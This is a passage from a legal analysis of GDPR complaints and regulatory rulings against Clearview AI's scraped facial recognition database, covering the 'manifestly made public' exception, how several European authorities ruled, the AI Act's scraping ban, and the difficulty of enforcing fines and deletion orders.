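To make the vectors, Clearview would also need an exception to the ban in Article 9. The obvious candidate is Article 9(2)(e), which allows processing data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". According to ITPro, Ton-That told the BBC that Clearview collects "only public data from the open internet". Privacy International argued that the exception does not apply.

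One objection is that other people post many of the photos. The hospital put the nurse's portrait on its staff page, and the nurse put her friend's face on the blog. Neither woman made that photo of herself public. The ICO made a similar point when it rejected any suggestion that people had voluntarily put all these images online. This objection does not cover a selfie that the nurse posts herself. But Clearview does not appear to check who posted a photo, so it would struggle to prove that the exception applies to any particular one.

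Privacy International also objected that Clearview keeps photos after people delete them or make them private. It is less certain that this defeats the exception, because the nurse did once make her selfie public, and Article 9(2)(e) has no express rule about people who change their minds. The objection is stronger against legitimate interests, where *SCHUFA* supports it.

The third complaint was that confusing privacy settings can lead people to publish photos without meaning to. The Court of Justice later took a similar view in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, holding that the exception applies only if a person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data available to the general public. On a website with privacy settings, the person must have made an informed choice to share the data with an unlimited number of people. A photo that is public only because of a default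 setting would probably fail this test.

Privacy International's best argument is that nobody published the vectors. The nurse chose to show people a photo, and Clearview turned it into a list of numbers that lets a machine find her in other photos. Clearview could answer that a vector contains nothing that was not already in the photo, and that anyone with the right software could compute one. But this answer doesn't account for the distinction in Recital 51 between photographs and biometric data. The law protects biometric data more strictly because of what people can do with it, and that protection would mean little if publishing a photo also gave up control of every vector computed from it.

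The Court of Justice has not decided this exact question. Its closest ruling is *Schrems v Meta* (2024), about a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court accepted that he might have made this fact manifestly public, but held that this did not allow Facebook to personalise his advertising using other data about his sexual orientation that it had obtained elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because Clearview derives its vectors from the published photo itself. But the court treated the exception as applying to particular data and not to everything related to them.

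The Court of Justice's ruling in *GC and Others* (2019) helps Clearview. The Court held that a search engine can use this exception when it links to a page on which people have made their own sensitive data public, so third parties can sometimes rely on it. However, the search engine in that case led people to the published information, whereas Clearview creates new biometric data from it.

### How the five authorities ruled

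Four of the five authorities found breaches of both Article 6 and Article 9. The ICO found that Clearview had met none of the conditions in Article 6 or Article 9(2), mainly because the company had not tried to show that it met any. The Garante rejected legitimate interests as a lawful basis after a short balancing exercise and found that Clearview had also breached the ban on processing biometric data. It ordered Clearview to stop processing and delete both ordinary and biometric data, as the EDPB noted in its summary.

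The Greek authority also found that Clearview had breached Articles 6 and 9, as part of a wider finding that the processing was neither lawful nor transparent. The Austrian authority found that Clearview had breached both articles when it processed the complainant's data.

The CNIL found a breach of Article 6 but not of Article 9. It still described the templates as sensitive data under Article 9 when it explained the size of the fine, so it agreed with the other regulators on how to classify them. Its order of November 2021 had not mentioned Article 9, and the committee that imposed the fine may have kept to the breaches in that order. The omission made no practical difference, since processing any personal data without a lawful basis is unlawful.

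These rulings reached the same result, but neither the ICO nor the Garante examined in detail whether publishing a photo also makes its vector public. No UK tribunal has considered the breaches yet.

### The EU's later ban on scraping for face databases

Privacy International argued in 2021 that existing law was enough to stop Clearview, and that the company caused the harms that data protection law was meant to remedy. The EU added a specific ban in 2024, when it adopted the AI Act. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through the "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or security cameras. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide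 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The new rule is much simpler to apply than the GDPR. An authority does not have to weigh anyone's interests or decide whether a person made a photo public, and the rule has no exception for databases that serve the police. A general crawler that copies every photo it finds and keeps the ones with faces closely fits the rule's description.

The AI Act's ban may nevertheless do less than the GDPR against Clearview as it now operates. The Act applies to foreign companies that put an AI system on the EU market or into service there, or whose system produces results used in the EU. Unlike the GDPR, it has no rule extending it to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. An American company that copies photos of people in France but sells searches only to police forces outside the EU could therefore fall outside the ban and still be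 subject to the GDPR. The ban would matter more if Clearview returned to the European market, or if a foreign client passed its search results to a police force in the EU.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban also support Privacy International's reading of the older law. In the Commission's view, no lawful basis in EU data protection law could justify untargeted scraping for a face database. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the ban is not part of UK law, so the UK case against Clearview still depends on Articles 6 and 9.

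## Transparency, fairness, purpose and individual rights

Before the complaints, two members of Privacy International's staff sent Clearview subject access requests, which ask under Article 15 for a copy of the data a controller holds on a person and an explanation of how it uses that data. One received three photos of himself and incomplete answers. The other received eight photos and, by mistake, a stranger's photo and name.

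Under Article 15, the controller must provide the photos and also explain why it uses the data, who receives them, how long it will keep them, where it got them, and how the person can have them corrected or deleted. Clearview replied that it had returned only public information. That may be true of the photos, but it does not excuse the missing answers, since people cannot learn from public sources who receives their face vectors or when Clearview will delete them. It also does not excuse Clearview's mistake of sending the stranger's photo and name, which may have been online, to somebody who had asked about a different person.

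One of the individual complaints that led to the CNIL's investigation concerned a woman who had a third party ask Clearview for her data. Clearview pointed them to an online form. After more than two months and three further emails, it asked for a photo and proof of identity, and pointed to the form again. It answered after seven letters and more than four months, although Article 12 normally allows one month and never more than three. The answer contained search results and a link to the privacy policy. Clearview did not respond to a request for erasure.

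### Telling people about the database

Article 14 of the GDPR is meant for people who don't know whom to ask about their data. A controller that obtains data from somewhere other than the data subject must tell that person, normally within a month, who it is, what kinds of data it has, where it got them, and why and on what lawful basis it uses them.

Clearview did not tell people that it was processing their data. Privacy International argued that this undermined their other rights too, because people cannot object to a database they have never heard of. The ICO agreed, and cited the missing notices as one reason Clearview had also breached the articles on individual rights. It found that people would learn of the processing only if they came across Clearview's website or read about the company in the media.

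Clearview could have tried to rely on the exception in Article 14(5)(b), which applies when informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It has the nurse's face but probably not her address, and looking up contact details for everyone in the database would mean collecting more data. But a controller that uses this exception must protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information it would otherwise have given them.

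Clearview rewrote its privacy policy in March 2021, two months before the complaints. The version that the CNIL later examined gave no lawful basis and no retention period, so it would not have met that condition. It also restricted access requests to two a year, and to data collected in the previous twelve months. Clearview may have taken these limits from California's consumer privacy law, which had similar ones at the time. The CNIL found no basis for them in the GDPR, especially as nothing suggested that Clearview deleted data after twelve months.

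The law firm Linklaters, in *UK – Empty threats?*, found it interesting that Clearview had not defended itself by pointing to its work against crime, which might have exempted it from some of these duties. UK law has such an exemption, but it applies only where compliance would be likely to hinder the prevention or detection of crime. The exemption could justify not telling a suspect that the police had searched for her, but using it to justify telling nobody about the database would be much harder.

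### Access, objection and erasure

The nurse must send Clearview a photo of herself to find out whether it already has others. The ICO called this a significant obstacle to using her rights. That criticism is understandable but slightly unfair, since many of the photos have no name attached and Clearview can find them only by comparing faces. The CNIL made a narrower and stronger objection, criticising Clearview for demanding a copy of the woman's ID when she had already supplied a photo and other identifying information.

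When it announced the complaints, Privacy International told people in the EU that they could ask Clearview to leave their biometric data out of clients' searches. Clearview had a similar arrangement for UK residents, which the ICO treated as a mitigating factor, but had ended it by the time of the fine. Leaving people out of searches does not erase their data, and the ICO noted that Clearview had not deleted any images from the database. To exclude the nurse from future results, Clearview would probably have to keep a vector of her face to recognise new photos of her.

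The ICO found breaches of the rights to correct data (Article 16), erase it (Article 17) and object to its use (Article 21), for the same reasons as for the right of access. It also found a breach of Article 22, which protects people from significant decisions made by software alone. This is the least convincing of its findings on individual rights, because Clearview's software ranks similar faces and the client decides whether they show the same person. The ICO did not identify any decision that the software makes by itself.

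It also found, under Article 35, that Clearview had never assessed the risks of its processing for UK residents. A controller must do this before it starts any processing that is likely to endanger people's rights, and the law lists large-scale use of special-category data as an example.

### Fairness and the comparison with Google

Article 5(1)(a) requires processing to be fair as well as lawful and transparent. Privacy International argued that Clearview's processing is unfair because people who appear in online photos do not reasonably expect a company to make them searchable by face. The ICO accepted this and found a breach of the fairness principle. The CNIL made the same point, but in its balancing test, as one reason Clearview could not rely on legitimate interests as a lawful basis.

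Clearview usually answers that the photos are public. After the ICO's fine, Clearview's chief executive said that the company complied with "all standards of privacy and law", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview CEO laments misrepresentation of facial recognition app*. Clearview also compares itself to Google, which copies public pages without asking the people on them. In one respect Clearview takes less than an ordinary search engine, because its crawlers save only the image and its metadata rather than the whole page.

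The comparison is weaker from the nurse's point of view. She probably expects a search for her name to find the hospital's staff page, and she can run that search herself and ask the hospital to change the page if she dislikes it. She can't search Clearview, where a stranger who photographs her in the street doesn't need her name to find her. The CNIL similarly distinguished between other people occasionally looking at public photos, which people might expect, and facial recognition software that the public cannot use and has mostly never heard of.

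Privacy International also claimed that Clearview ignores the instructions that websites use to keep crawlers out. This was partly right. The scrapers used by Clearview's contractors ignore these instructions, which are set out in a file called robots.txt. Clearview's own crawler follows them, and it collects most of the images, according to First-tier Tribunal findings quoted by the Upper Tribunal. But the contractors' scrapers target single sites that have many images and are likely to interest Clearview's clients, so Clearview disregards the instructions on some of the sites where they would protect the most people.

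Even if Clearview fully obeyed robots.txt, its processing could still be unfair. The file records the wishes of the website's owner, and the nurse has no control over what the hospital puts in it. A hospital that wants patients to find it through Google also has a good reason to allow crawlers.

### Using photos for a different purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires controllers to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Privacy International argued that Clearview breaches this principle of purpose limitation. For example, a hospital may publish a nurse's portrait to show patients who works there, and identifying suspects for foreign police forces is unrelated to that purpose.

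Privacy International's argument depends on the hospital's original purpose still applying to the portrait after another company copies it. Clearview could reply that it collected the portrait itself and has kept the same purpose ever since. On this reading, the purpose limitation principle holds the hospital to the original purpose and Clearview only to its own.

The Italian authority, the Garante, accepted that broader reading and found that Clearview had breached purpose limitation by using the photos for purposes other than those for which people had put them online. This reading protects people better, because otherwise any company could escape the original purpose by copying the data. But it also makes almost any reuse of public material suspect, including by search engines, unless the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists factors for deciding compatibility,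 and Clearview does badly on three of them: the link between the purposes, the nature of the data and the possible consequences for people.

The ICO made no finding on purpose limitation, although it had evidence that could have supported one. Clearview had told the ICO that it offered its service only to criminal law enforcement agencies, but then offered the service to the Ukrainian government to identify Russian soldiers and the dead on both sides. That offer would be a change in Clearview's own purpose, so it would count even on the narrower reading. The ICO mentioned the offer only when it set the fine, as an example of how the service could expand and become riskier. It relied instead on storage limitation (Article 5(1)(e)), because Clearview had no policy on how long to keep data.

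The CNIL left out purpose limitation too. In Greece, the authority's findings on the general principles concerned lawfulness and transparency, according to the law firm Willkie (2022). The four authorities that fined Clearview in 2022 found these breaches, apart from those of Articles 6 and 9:

| Subject | ICO | CNIL | Garante | Greek authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose limitation (Article 5(1)(b)) | No | No | Yes | No |
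| Storage limitation (Article 5(1)(e)) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Informing people (Article 14) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access (Article 15) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU representative (Article 27) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | Yes | No | No | No |

A "No" means only that the authority did not find a breach. The CNIL, for example, said that most people were unaware of Clearview's software, but its order had not included Article 14.

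### Police use of Clearview in the UK

Privacy International also argued that UK police forces could not lawfully use Clearview, and asked the ICO to assess this. The police have separate rules, in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which allow them to use biometric data to identify people only when strictly necessary.

The Court of Appeal had already ruled on another form of police facial recognition in 2020. It found that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully in several respects when using cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force had not properly assessed the risks to people's data or done enough to check the software for bias, as Trowers & Hamlins, another law firm, noted. The court also thought officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist. Clearview's database is more troubling in this respect, since it can include anyone with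 a photo online. The police could answer that a Clearview search starts from a picture of one person under investigation, whereas a street camera scans everyone who passes.

The ICO does not appear to have published any assessment of this question. In its penalty notice, it recorded that some of the trial searches produced matches, but it used the trials as evidence that the database contained many UK residents and did not consider whether the police were allowed to run them. The First-tier Tribunal said that the ICO could act against a UK force that used Clearview unlawfully, but that the law enforcement rules were not part of the case.

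The matter was less urgent by then because the trials had ended and Clearview had removed access from UK internet addresses. But a regulator can also examine past use. In February 2021, for example, the Swedish authority fined Sweden's police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview unlawfully. Privacy International knew of this action when it filed its complaints.

### Orders to delete European faces

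The ICO ordered Clearview to delete UK residents' data, stop processing it and not offer its service to UK customers. According to a summary by Willkie (2022), Clearview must carry out an impact assessment and send the ICO the results before it resumes the processing or the service. This condition is surprisingly mild, because an impact assessment would not give Clearview a lawful basis for processing the data.

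The order is also difficult to comply with, because a photo does not show where somebody lives. Clearview told the ICO in July 2020 that it could not say how many images of UK residents it had. Linklaters considered literal compliance technically impossible. The ICO replied that Clearview could do for the UK what it had agreed to do for Illinois, which the ICO would accept as "practical compliance".

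The Illinois measures show that Clearview can exclude photos by place when it has to. It can also exclude whole sites, since it already keeps its crawlers away from tens of thousands of adult websites. A British version of these measures could skip web addresses ending in ".uk", which would exclude many hospital staff pages. But it would miss the nurse's holiday photo if a friend posted it on an American platform without location data, and it would remove photos of tourists in London who have never lived in the UK.

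The Illinois filter also works only after the crawler has copied a photo, and Clearview agreed to block searches of photos already in the database rather than delete them. The ICO was therefore prepared to accept much less than its order requires. That may be sensible, since the alternative of checking where everyone in the database lives would require Clearview to find out more about them.

### Attempts to enforce the decisions

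Article 27 requires most foreign companies covered by the GDPR to appoint a representative in the EU, which is why the Italian and Austrian authorities ordered Clearview to appoint one. A representative would have given people and regulators someone to contact, but would not have been liable for Clearview's fines.

Clearview does not appear to have paid any of the fines. In the UK it does not have to yet, because the ICO cannot enforce the penalty until all appeals have ended. In France, Clearview did not answer the CNIL's first order or two reminders, and it did not attend the hearing that led to the €20 million fine. When it failed to show that it had complied, the CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million, or €100,000 a day for 52 days.

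Regulators have difficulty enforcing penalties against Clearview because it has no offices or staff in Europe. The ICO could ask the High Court to order payment, but Linklaters doubted that even the threat of contempt of court would work on a company with no presence in the UK. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce foreign penalties. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, told Politico that he had offered to drop the fine if Clearview deleted the data and stayed out of the UK, and that Clearview had declined. The company had already left the UK market, so it presumably objected to deleting the data.

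Regulators and campaigners have since turned their attention to the people who run Clearview. When the Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024, it said it was investigating whether it could hold the directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and in Austria some deliberate misuse of personal data is punishable by up to a year in prison. A conviction would make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe, even if Clearview never paid a fine.

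Prosecutors would have to prove that the managers intended to make an unlawful profit or to harm somebody. In May 2022, the ICO judged Clearview's breaches negligent and described its belief that European law did not apply as "apparently sincerely held". That belief is harder to defend now that so many authorities have ruled against the company.
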